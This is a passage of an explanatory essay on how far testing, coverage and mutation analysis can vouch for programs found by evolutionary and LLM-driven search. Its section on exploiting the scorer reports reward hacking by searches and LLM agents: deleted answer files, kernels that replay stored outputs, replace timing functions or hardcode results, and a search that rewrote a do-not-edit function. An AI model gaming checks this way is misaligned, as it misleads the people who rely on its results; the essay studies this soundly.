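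A search has much less room to exploit the hardware's electrical behaviour when it produces software for an ordinary processor. Such processors are designed to keep that behaviour from affecting the program, so a line of code with no path to the output can affect little beyond timing and memory use. Someone debugging an evolved program can at least rely on the code as a description of what the machine will do.

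### Short controllers from LLM-driven search

The 59-line lander controller that Guo and colleagues found has little in common with bloated program trees. An engineer who wants the craft to brake earlier can see which number to change.

Guo and colleagues also claim that engineers can verify, audit and certify such a program, but they report no proof, audit or experiment with readers to support this. They name two measures of interpretability, the number of lines and the complexity of the program's branching, but give results only for the number of lines. Those results are hard to interpret because the text says longer searches shortened the code from 80 lines to 59, while the table gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter searches.

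The controller reached 200 points on 70% of flights, but its average score was only 144. (If the success rates come from ten flights, as the fitness scores do, it succeeded on just one more flight than the neural network.) If the 144 comes from the same flights as the 70%, the other 30% averaged 12 points or less, since 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 12 is about 144. Guo and colleagues themselves observe that evolved controllers tend to either succeed decisively or fail completely, but they don't explain what went wrong on the failed flights. If somebody had found the cause in the 59 lines and removed it, that would be real evidence that the program is easy to debug.

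LLMs can do some of the diagnosis during a search. Hu and colleagues showed their LLM pictures of what a candidate had done, such as a car's route around a track, and asked it to identify weaknesses and revise the code. The resulting racing controllers averaged 96.4 out of 100 in testing, compared with 79.3 for a similar search without the pictures. The LLM could see obvious faults, such as the car leaving the track on a bend, so it could make progress without knowing what each line was originally for.

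### Whether the comments can be trusted

Hu and colleagues asked twenty graduate students with computer science backgrounds to review their programs. The students reported that they could understand the code and that the detailed comments were particularly helpful. The researchers do not report testing whether the students understood it correctly, for example by asking them to predict what a controller would do.

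This matters because several of the comments are wrong. In the best racing controller, one comment describes a "gradual increase" in throttle on straights. The line adds 0.05 to the current throttle value, but the program resets that value to zero at every step, so once the car is moving the throttle on a straight is always 0.05. Another comment describes less throttle in significant turns, but the code sets the throttle to 1 minus the amount of steering. At a steering value of 0.6, the throttle is 0.4, eight times its value on a straight. The program also builds filters to detect grass and kerbs but never uses them. The kerb filter could not have worked, because it selects hues of 180 and above on a scale that ends at 179.

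The lander controller also has comments that don't match its code. One comment mentions the right engine next to an action that the program's header defines as firing the left one. When a leg touches the ground, the program sets its angle correction to zero, but the comment describes this as giving priority to staying upright.

Both controllers work well in the examples that Hu and colleagues show. The mistakes in the comments don't affect the score, because the computer ignores comments, but they can mislead anyone who uses the comments to find a fault. People also write wrong comments, or forget to update them when the code changes. Here, though, the selection step did not check the explanation against the code, as is also the case with an LLM's recorded reasons for its edits.

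Two older experiments measured how well people work with machine-made patches, which are small bug fixes that a tool generates. In *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012) tested more than 150 people on 40 patches for 32 real defects. People found the machine-made patches slightly harder to maintain than human ones, but the result reversed when the researchers added automatically generated documentation of what each machine-made patch did. In 2014, Tao, Kim and colleagues gave 95 people debugging tasks and either the location of the bug or a machine-made patch. Good patches helped people fix the bugs correctly, but people given poor patches did worse than those given only the location.

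These experiments concern small changes to programs that people had written, so they tell us less about a controller that comes entirely from a search. They suggest that machine-generated code is not inherently hard to maintain, and that an accurate explanation can make up for the lack of a human author.

### Readable code that still needs explaining

The most prominent example of readable search-generated code is in Google's data centres, where a rule found by AlphaEvolve helps Borg, Google's scheduling system, assign jobs to machines. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It said that having the rule as human-readable code made it easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization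 as a Service* (2026) also describes the commercial product's output as human-readable. The advantages Google DeepMind lists are sensible reasons to prefer a short rule to a neural network, but they come from the developer's own description rather than a debugging experiment.

Researchers have looked much more closely at a similar set of rules, which FunSearch found for online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin of fixed capacity while using as few bins as possible. Each rule gives every bin a priority, and the item goes into the bin with the highest priority. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez tested this claim in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) by trying to interpret the rules.

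The easiest rule, c12, is a 25-line list of if-statements for bins that hold 150 units and items of 20 to 100. If the item would leave 7 units or less in a bin, the priority is between 1 and 4, with higher values for tighter fits. If it would leave more than 21 units, the priority is 0.99. In between, the priority ranges from 0.9 to 0.98. An empty bin is always available and always gets 0.99, so a bin with one of these lower priorities is never chosen, and ten of the 25 lines are useless.

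Herrmann and Pallez could also suggest why c12 works. No item is smaller than 20, so any space smaller than that left in a bin is wasted, and the rule only accepts waste of up to 7 units. On average, c12 does 2.0% better than the standard rule of always choosing the tightest fit. With fewer than 90 items it does worse, because it leaves many bins open for later items that never come.

Another rule, c14, has only five lines. It computes a score for each bin from the bin's remaining space and the size of the item, makes the score negative unless the item fits exactly, and then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. Every line is plain arithmetic, but it isn't clear why a bin's priority should depend on the previous bin. Herrmann and Pallez write that the program can't be interpreted any further from its code alone, and they needed several sets of experiments to work out what it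 does. If the item fits a bin exactly, the rule puts it there. Otherwise, it chooses the open bin with the most room, as long as at least about 20 units would be left over. If less would be left, it opens a new bin.

So readable code is not necessarily code that anybody understands. Anyone who knows Python can say what each line of c14 computes, but two specialists, Herrmann and Pallez, needed a series of experiments to work out what the five lines do together. They concluded in a talk, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* (2025), that interpretation still needed human expertise and an understanding of the problem. Once they had the explanation, they could write a rule with two adjustable numbers that was simpler and more efficient than the evolved ones and worked for a much wider range of item sizes.

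## What passing the tests shows when the tests chose the program

An engineer who cannot explain a program can still test it. Suppose a lander controller touches down safely on 3,000 simulated flights with random starting conditions. If an engineer finished writing the controller before generating those flights, the result is good evidence that it seldom crashes. If a search tried a million controllers on the same 3,000 flights and returned one that never crashed, the evidence is much weaker, because a million controllers probably include some that were just lucky on those flights.

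### How many tests a search needs

A single program that fails on at least a fraction p of inputs gets a random input right with probability at most 1 − p, so it passes N independent random tests with probability at most (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.001, or one failure in a thousand inputs, this upper limit falls to 5% at about 3,000 tests.

Now suppose a search tries K candidates, all of them fixed before anybody draws the tests, and all of them at least this bad. (K counts candidates here, not flights as in the lander's fitness formula.) The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the probability that some bad candidate passes is at most K(1 − p)^N. To keep this below a small number δ, an engineer can use the fact that (1 − p)^N is never more than e^(−pN), and solve K × e^(−pN) ≤ δ for N:

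N ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / p

With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers:

| Candidates (K) | Tests needed (N) |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | about 9,900 |
| 1,000,000 | about 16,800 |
| all 1,000-bit programs (2^1000) | about 696,000 |

A million candidates need less than six times as many tests as one, because the number of tests required grows only logarithmically with K. If the search skips the extra tests and uses only 3,000, and each of the million candidates fails on 0.1% of inputs, about 50,000 of them will pass on average.

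The last row of the table is for searches that adapt to their results, as evolutionary searches do. Suppose a candidate lands safely on every flight except number 812, and a mutation then makes it fire the left engine in exactly the conditions of flight 812. The search keeps the mutation because the program now lands safely on that flight, so this landing is little evidence about other flights. Since the new program was not among the candidates fixed in advance, a safe value of K has to count every program the search could have reached, whatever the tests had been.

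That can be an enormous number. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of plain text, or about two lines of code. For programs of 2,000 characters, the formula gives about 11 million tests. This is a worst case, since most strings of 2,000 characters are not programs and no search could reach all the rest. An engineer can avoid the problem by drawing new tests for every candidate. Each candidate then exists before its tests do, so K is just the number of candidates the search tried. In a simulator, the new tests may add almost no computing time, because every candidate has to fly N flights anyway.

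### Testing only the winner

A solution that takes less testing is to use held-out tests, which are not used in the search. After the search ends, the engineer runs the winner on 3,000 new random tests. Because the winner was fixed before these tests were drawn, K is 1 no matter how many candidates the search tried. If the winner fails on 0.1% of inputs or more, it has less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000.

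Held-out tests become weaker evidence each time the engineer reuses them. Suppose the winner fails, and the engineer learns only that it failed, runs another search and tries again, up to ten times. About 5,300 tests are then enough to keep the chance of accepting a bad program below 5%. But if the engineer adds the failed tests to the search, they help select the next winner, so that winner needs new ones.

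All these numbers rest on some assumptions:

- The tests are independent random draws from the conditions the program will meet in use. A controller's measurements within one flight depend on each other, so one test is a whole flight.
- The check on each result is right.
- The program has to pass every test. A search that ranks candidates by average score may return a program that fails many of them, like the lander controller that reached 200 points on 70% of flights.

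The formula also doesn't account for coverage, which measures which lines of the program the tests exercised. It can also be too pessimistic, because near-copies of a program tend to fail on the same inputs, so a search full of them has fewer chances to produce a faulty program that passes by luck.

When a person edits a program until the tests pass, passing becomes weaker evidence that the program is correct, just as it does in a search, so K should include every version that person might have tried.

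The programmer's theory matters here because it can make a program more likely to be correct before any testing starts. The formula gives the chance that a bad program passes, but the chance that a passing program is bad also depends on the share of programs that were correct to begin with. In an invented example, an engineer's programs are correct nine times out of ten and otherwise fail on 0.1% of inputs. If one of them passes 3,000 tests drawn after it was finished, the probability that it is correct is more than 99%. In a second invented example, a million candidates are fixed before 3,000 tests are drawn, and 1,000 of them are correct while the rest fail on 0.1% of inputs. About 50,000 bad candidates pass along with the 1,000 correct ones, so a candidate picked at random from those that passed has only a 2% chance of being correct.

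### How often searched programs fail on new inputs

In *Iterative Genetic Improvement*, Yuan and Banzhaf (2022) measured how much several search methods overfit to their tests. They made 200 list-processing tasks by generating random programs of 10 to 15 nodes and recording 100 input/output examples from each. Each method had up to an hour per task to find a program that got all 100 examples right, and stopped when it found one. Yuan and Banzhaf then used the original programs to produce 100 new examples per task.

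| Search method | Tasks solved | Solutions that held up on new examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings (the sampling method behind STOKE) | 24 | 23 | 96% |
| Iterative genetic improvement, beam search version | 141 | 133 | 94% |
| Iterative genetic improvement, genetic programming version | 136 | 122 | 90% |
| Genetic programming | 65 | 57 | 88% |
| Hill climbing | 80 | 68 | 85% |
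| Simulated annealing | 62 | 51 | 82% |

Yuan and Banzhaf's own method, iterative genetic improvement, starts from a random program and searches for small sets of edits that improve it. Hill climbing keeps a random change only if it improves the program. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that makes the program worse, but less often as the search goes on.

Between 4% and 18% of the programs that were right on all 100 examples went wrong on new ones. The true share of faulty programs is probably higher, because a program that fails on 1% of inputs still has a 37% chance of getting all 100 new examples right. Metropolis-Hastings had the lowest failure rate, but it solved only 24 tasks, and Yuan and Banzhaf point out that these were relatively easy.

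The length of the programs may explain some of the differences. There are far fewer short programs than long ones, so a short program is less likely to fit the examples by luck. Simulated annealing overfitted most, and its solutions were the longest, at 22.5 nodes on average. Yuan and Banzhaf suggest continuing a search after its first success and then choosing the shortest solution. But hill climbing found the shortest programs, at 10.4 nodes, and still did worse than genetic programming, so length can't explain all of the differences. The experiment also didn't include people writing programs for the same tasks, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better.

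Results for LLM-driven search are mixed. Pelleriti and colleagues examined runs in which the search had used public test scores on problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. They rescored the best programs from 30 run-problem pairs on the contest's private tests. Two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

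*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) had reached a more favourable conclusion on the same ten problems. Submitting the program with the best public score to the private tests gave an average rating of 1923.5. Submitting the top five and counting whichever did best raised the average only to 1927.0, and the paper reported no significant evidence of overfitting. But this comparison mainly shows that the top program was about as good as the next four. If all five had overfitted to the public tests in the same way, the two averages would still be close.

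*AgenticEvolve* gives better evidence that the gains from a search can carry over to new problems. It tested evolved rules for online bin packing on problems that no method had seen, and measured how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum. The standard rule of always choosing the tightest fit used 5.8% more, and FunSearch's rule used 5.3% more. AgenticEvolve's rules averaged between 2.9% and 4.1% more, depending on the LLM. Rules from two simpler LLM-driven searches used 5.0 to 5.6% more, about the same as FunSearch's.

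Part of the gain from a search can also disappear outside it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to improve probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The evolved programs' gains were smaller on the test data than during the search. This is expected when a search picks the highest of many scores, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. A searched controller will therefore probably do somewhat worse in use than it did in the search, even if nothing is seriously wrong with it.

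### Searches that exploit the scorer

Held-out tests catch overfitting only if the scorer works correctly. A program that exploits a flaw in the scorer will pass the held-out tests as easily as the tests that selected it. Researchers call exploiting such a flaw reward hacking.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 case in which the software researcher Robert Feldt tried to evolve a program that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the program varies the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft smoothly. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but programs that seemed nearly perfect appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked so hard that the force became too large for the simulator to store, and the number rolled over to zero. The simulator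 treated zero force as no stress on the aircraft or its pilot and gave a perfect score.

Two further cases come from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and counting the tests each changed version passes. Researchers gave it a buggy sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test code then gave every candidate a perfect score.

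Lehman and colleagues explain that people had written such tests with human programmers in mind. Nobody who understood the purpose of sorting would hand in a program that returned an empty list, so nobody had thought to test for it. A search is constrained only by what people put into the score, so it can miss many requirements that a human programmer would meet without being tested on them.

We can't tell from these stories how often reward hacking happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) give some rates for LLM-driven search in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, which reviewed 600 runs on five tasks. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The winning program scheduled only three of them, but the scorer accepted this and gave it about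 five times the score of the best of 8,000 programs that the LLM had written without evolution.

Only three of the 120 runs on that task ended with a program of this kind, but anyone choosing the best program from all the runs would have picked one of those three. An exploit can also spread within a run, because high-scoring programs become parents. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300 transactions, the advantage of evolution over unevolved programs shrank from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

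On another task, writing a scheduler for requests to an LLM, the scorer accepted programs that answered only 2% of the requests. In 22 of 120 runs, the best program failed a check on how many requests it answered. But on two geometry tasks, where the scorers validated the output themselves, none of the 240 runs ended with an exploit. The choice of LLM also mattered, since with a different model, every winning program the researchers checked on the transaction task scheduled all 300 transactions.

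### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known recent case comes from the Japanese company Sakana AI. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which LLMs translate operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. An evolutionary search then looks for faster versions. The kernels should have been easy to check, because the PyTorch operation determines the correct output for every input. The system compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and ranked those that matched by speed. Sakana reported that its kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with speedups of 50 times or more on some.

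Sakana soon had to apologise. In a statement quoted in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had used it in a number of cases to avoid the correctness check. *Kevin* (2025), on another project that used the same set of tasks, explains a flaw that fits this description. The evaluation code ran the PyTorch version first, and the kernel under test then reused the same memory for its output. The correct answers were still there, so a kernel passed even if it computed only part of the output.

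Sakana later made its checks stricter. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that existing tests for generated kernels had exploitable loopholes and too little variety, and introduced a new set. According to the summary in *Kernel Contracts* (2026), the stricter tests showed that some kernels had passed the old ones with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, for example by hardcoding the outputs for particular inputs. These kernels failed silently on other inputs they were meant to handle. Hardcoding exploits the tests and is also an extreme case of overfitting, since the program is right only on the tested inputs.

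Stricter checks continue to find such kernels. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels written by LLM agents, or 14.5% of all submissions. Of these, 259 did the arithmetic at lower precision than the task required and converted the result back, 134 replaced the functions that timed the kernel, and 67 stored the correct output during the correctness check and replayed it during timing. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested kernels on hidden inputs drawn from four distributions, then had two LLMs look for cheating in the code of 453 kernels that had passed and still appeared faster than PyTorch.

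### Closing the loopholes

Fixing the scorer often solves the problem. GenProg produced working repairs once researchers changed its scoring or banned certain behaviour. Exploits also tend to be easy to notice, as in Feldt's case, because they score too well too soon. An exploit that raised the score by only 3% would be much easier to miss.

Finding all the loopholes in advance is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. AlphaEvolve's developers had added an LLM critic that looked for common loopholes before a search began. Users found the critic valuable, but new exploits still often appeared during the search.

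Instructions to the LLM don't always keep the search within its limits either. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), researchers evolved rules for deciding what an LLM should drop from its limited working memory. The scorer didn't check how many items a rule kept, and the search found programs that ignored the limit. In one run, it did this by rewriting a function that a comment had marked as not to be edited. The researchers added a check on the number of items and rejected that program.

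Vesper, a system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), has a separate LLM agent read every candidate that passes the tests. If the agent thinks a program exploits the scorer, the search may not use that program as a parent, so later programs can't inherit the exploit from it. This is code review during the search, and it depends on the reviewer recognising what the program is doing. A reviewer would easily spot a scheduler that drops 297 of 300 transactions, but could miss a braking program that relies on an overflow inside the simulator, because the program's own code appears only to brake very hard.

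### Reliability that testing cannot establish

Even if the scorer is sound and the engineer uses new tests for the final program, testing has a limit, which also applies to code people write. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take to show that software is safe enough for uses such as flight control. The usual requirement is a failure probability between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for a mission of one to ten hours.

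A system that just meets a requirement of a 10^−9 probability of failure in ten hours fails once in about 10^10 hours on average. A tester with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years.

The formula for searches leads to the same conclusion. A flight controller that reads its inputs ten times a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours, so it may fail on no more than about 2.8 × 10^−15 of its inputs. With p set to that value and δ to 0.05, a program fixed in advance must run for about 3.4 million years without failing. If a search uses the same tests to pick the program from a million candidates, it must run for about 19 million years. Nobody can run either test, so at this level of reliability it hardly matters whether a person or a search wrote the program.

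One way around the problem that Butler and Finelli considered is to test a program, repair each fault and extrapolate from the drop in its failure rate. In an experiment they cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

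Another way to guard against faults that tests miss is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions written by people failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Voting among programs from separate searches could have the same weakness, especially if the searches used the same fitness function, since the programs could then exploit the same loopholes.

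People also write faulty code. The 27 versions in the Knight and Leveson experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, close to the 0.1% in the examples above. A program with a 0.07% failure rate would pass 100 random tests 93% of the time, and 3,000 tests about 12% of the time.

Faster testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that takes one input a day could be tested to the same standard in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second, but few control systems take inputs so rarely. Simulation can also shorten testing. A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time on 10,000 computers could cover 3.4 million years of flight in about four months. However, the result would apply to the simulated aircraft, not necessarily the real one, and Feldt's braking programs were also perfect in simulation.

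Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that we can claim only "relatively modest" levels of reliability on scientific grounds. Butler and Finelli write that for higher levels, the choice of method has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning that no experiment can confirm.

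## What test coverage misses

The number of tests a program has passed doesn't show which parts of it the tests ran. A lander controller could pass 3,000 test flights in calm air without running the lines that handle gusts. Testers therefore also measure coverage, or how much of a program's code or logic the tests have exercised.

### Three measures of coverage

Suppose a heater should come on only if the room is cold and the door is closed:

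```
power = 0
if cold and door_closed:
    power = 100
```

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line at least once. If a program should act only when the room is cold and the door is closed, one test with both conditions true can be enough, but that test would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

Branch coverage, which aviation documents call decision coverage, requires every decision to come out both true and false. Adding a second test, in a warm room with the door closed, meets this requirement. This test would catch the mistyped "or", because the heater would turn on. It wouldn't show that a programmer had forgotten to check the door, because the door is closed in both tests.

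Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes a third test, in a cold room with the door open. Only the door differs from the first test, so if the heater now stays off, the door caused the change.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains why aviation uses MC/DC. Testing every combination of n conditions takes 2^n tests, while MC/DC can take as few as n + 1. Two decisions in the software of five airborne systems had 36 conditions or more. Testing every combination of 36 independent conditions would take 69 billion tests, or about 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC might take 37 tests.

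The tutorial covers DO-178B, which aircraft software developers then followed to get US approval. DO-178B requires statement coverage for software at levels A to C, branch coverage at levels A and B, and MC/DC only at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. Its successor, DO-178C, keeps these requirements.

### A heater that passes every test

An engineer wants a heater to run at 10 × (20 − T) percent of full power, where T is the room's temperature. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 100 count as 100. A search returns this program:

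```
power = 10 * (20 - T) + 1000 * (T % 1)
if power > 100: power = 100
if power < 0: power = 0
```

T % 1 is the part of T after the decimal point, so it is zero at every whole degree. The engineer tests the program at each whole degree from 0 to 30, and it therefore gives the right answer all 31 times. The tests also achieve full branch coverage, because the test at 0 degrees triggers the upper limit, the test at 30 triggers the lower one, and the test at 15 triggers neither. Each "if" contains only one condition, so the tests achieve MC/DC as well.

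At 21.5 degrees, the room is already too warm and the heater should be off. But the first part of the formula gives −15, the second adds 500, and the program caps the total of 485 at 100, so the heater runs at full power.

The extra term has no effect on the tested inputs, but it changes the output on others. If the engineer deleted it, all 31 results would stay the same, and the program would happen to be correct. But in the binary search programs that Wolfson and colleagues evolved, deleting some seemingly useless code would have introduced a bug.

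Coverage can reveal a fault like this when the program puts it in a branch that the tests never take. Suppose the search had instead added the line "if T % 1 > 0: power = 100" to a correct program. The whole-degree tests would never make that condition true, and a coverage tool would flag the line. The arithmetic version does nearly the same thing without a branch, so the tool has nothing to flag. Genetic programming often builds rules out of arithmetic, and LLM-driven search can too. A single call to c14, the five-line bin-packing rule, runs every line of it, but Herrmann and Pallez needed several sets of experiments to understand the rule.

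Testing the heater program at three random temperatures between 0 and 30 degrees would expose its fault 96% of the time, because the program is wrong at about 65% of temperatures in that range. An engineer might still test only whole degrees, on the assumption that nobody designing a heater would make it behave differently at 21 and 21.5. That assumption is about how a program's author thinks, so it doesn't apply to a program that nobody wrote.

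### Coverage is a weak guide to human code too

The heater is an invented example, but researchers have found that coverage is a fairly weak guide to how many faults a set of tests will catch in programs people wrote. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, found a moderate to high correlation between coverage and the faults caught. However, larger sets of tests tend to have higher coverage and catch more faults simply because they contain more tests. After the researchers controlled for the number of tests, the correlation was typically low to moderate. Stricter measures of coverage were no more informative than simple ones. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but is a poor target.

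*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, from the same 2014 conference, is more favourable to coverage. According to the study, developers, unlike researchers, seldom compare many sets of tests for one program and usually want to judge the one set they have. Across many open-source projects, statement coverage was the best predictor of how many artificial faults the tests would catch, ahead of branch coverage and other stricter measures. These faults were small changes to working programs, so the result carries over to search-generated code only if that code also goes wrong in small ways.

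### The competent programmer hypothesis

Mutation testing judges a program's tests by checking whether they catch small artificial faults. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed it in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus in place of a plus. It then runs the tests on every mutant. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it. *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025) describes surviving mutants as a sign of potential weaknesses in the tests.

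In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980), the researchers set out how mutation testing could even show that a program P is correct:

1. Either P is correct, or some program close to P is.
2. P gives the right answer on every test.
3. Every close program that behaves differently from P gives a different answer on at least one test, and is therefore wrong.

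It follows that P is correct. Premise 1 is the competent programmer hypothesis. Budd and colleagues justify it by assuming that the programmer is competent and has "a good understanding" of the task. Since nobody can try every close program, testers usually make only single changes. They rely on the coupling effect, the conjecture that tests that catch simple errors will also catch much more complex ones.

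For the heater, mutation testing works better than coverage. When a tool changes the 1000 to 1001, the mutant still passes all 31 tests, so the engineer learns that no test checks that number. The mutant that changes it to 0 also passes them all, and it is the correct program. Premise 1 is therefore true of the heater, but premise 3 is false because the tests are too weak.

In a bloated program, most mutants may survive because they change idle code, and the engineer has to work out which survivors matter.

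Premise 1 can also be false. GenProg "repaired" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list. The result is far from a program that sorts, and killing every mutant of it would show only that the tests distinguish it from other programs that don't sort. A program grown from random trees could be just as far from a correct one, because nobody who understood the task shaped it. The hypothesis is more plausible for a search that starts from an engineer's working controller and mostly adjusts its numbers.

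LLMs learn from human code, so their mistakes might resemble human ones. The 2025 paper on mutation testing lists low pass rates and errors among the problems of LLM-written code, but a pass rate doesn't measure how far a failing program is from a correct one. Some faults in AI-written code are clearly more than small slips. Some of the kernels that *SOL-ExecBench* rejected replayed a stored answer, and changing one operator would not fix them. But the agents that wrote those kernels were competing for speed, and an LLM that writes a program on request may fail in more ordinary ways.

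In some cases, the competence of the code's author doesn't matter. Budd and colleagues studied decision tables, in which each rule lists the conditions that must be true or false and the actions to take. They defined a set of mutants for these tables and proved that tests which use every rule and kill all the mutants also rule out every table that has the same conditions and actions but behaves differently. A table with 10 conditions and 6 rules has 60 entries and at most 120 of these mutants, so killing them takes at most 120 tests, compared with 1,024 to try every combination of conditions.

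The proof requires, among other things, that no two rules have the same actions. This is a severe restriction for a lander that can only fire one of three engines or do nothing. The proof also assumes that at least one table with those conditions and actions is correct. If all its assumptions hold, the proof applies equally to tables found by search and tables written by engineers.

### Errors that never reach the output

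A test can run a faulty line and still pass because later steps hide the error. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, give the example of a program that should add 2 to a number and then take the remainder after dividing by 4, but multiplies by 3 instead of adding 2. For an input of 5, the faulty program gets 15 and the correct one gets 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the test passes. An input of 4 reveals the fault, because the faulty program gets 12, which leaves 0, and the correct one gets 6, which leaves 2.

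Errors disappear like this very often in large evolved programs. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, evolved ten programs to compute the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), where each number is the sum of the previous two. After 1,000 generations with no limit on length, the programs had between 771 and 131,159 nodes. Five of them were right on all 20 test cases.

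Langdon then reran the programs, replacing the value at one node with a random number, and repeated this for every node and every test case. Of the 9.7 million outputs, 99.7% stayed the same. Every test ran every node, so statement coverage was complete, but the tests were insensitive to what most of the nodes computed.

The chance that an error survives falls with the number of operations it has to pass through on its way to the output:

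share of errors surviving d levels ≈ e^(−d/k), with k between 3 and 5

Between 4% and 14% of errors survived after 10 levels, and less than 2% survived after 20. The size of the error made little difference, since adding 1 to a value gave much the same results as replacing it with a random number.

Langdon's general explanation is that computing destroys information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, so later steps can't depend on which pair produced it. In these programs, many errors ended at a multiplication by zero, and others at a function that looks up an earlier answer and returns a default value if that answer doesn't exist. The heater's extra term also multiplies by zero whenever the temperature is a whole number, so the tests can't distinguish 1000 from any other number.

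Some evolved code can never affect the output. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes large programs with whole branches that each always produce a constant, so replacing a branch with its constant changes nothing. An error in one of these branches is harmless, but an error that is multiplied by zero is harmless only while the multiplier stays zero. Langdon calls this masking of errors a "two edged sword" because it makes programs robust but also lets bugs escape testing and perhaps affect a customer later.

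More tests may not help much. In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, Langdon generated random formulas of 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications. Changes deep inside them seldom affected the score, even with 1,501 test cases.

These programs are extreme cases, because most searches don't continue for hundreds of generations after finding a solution. In the smallest of the ten Fibonacci programs, 7.5% of the errors changed at least one output, compared with 0.03% in the program with the lowest rate. A 59-line lander controller has far fewer levels in which an error could disappear. But control code often ends in a step that hides errors. The heater's limits turn both 150 and 160 into 100, and the lander's controller reduces all its calculations to a choice between four actions.

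Deeply nested code written by people has the same problem. In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, Langdon (2024) changed a C image-processing program. More than 53% of the changed versions compiled and produced identical output, and almost none of the changes more than 30 function calls deep had any external effect.

Errors disappeared before reaching the output much less often when Jahangirova and colleagues tested small pieces of human-written code separately. For 386 real bugs in Java projects, errors disappeared before reaching the output of the function that contained the bug in 0% of cases. For 132 bugs in a compiler, they also checked the output of the whole program, and errors disappeared before reaching it in 11.4% of cases. Developers had already found and fixed these bugs, so the sample probably under-represented bugs that rarely cause visible errors. Even for artificial faults,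 though, the figure for single functions was only 3.7%.

By testing each function separately, human programmers can catch many errors that tests of the whole program miss. Langdon (2024) similarly recommends placing many checks throughout a program, so that one of them can catch an error near where it occurs. But each check needs a correct value to compare against. A programmer who writes a function to calculate a lander's stopping distance knows what it should return. An engineer can read the value at any node of an evolved program, but often nobody knows what that value should be.

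### Tracing code to requirements

Under the aviation software standard DO-178B, engineers write tests from the requirements, not from the code. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that people who write tests from the code tend to accept whatever it does as correct. After running the tests, engineers measure coverage to find code that the tests missed, which might do something outside the requirements. Somebody also has to compare each line's behaviour with the requirement it serves, because running the line doesn't show that it's correct.

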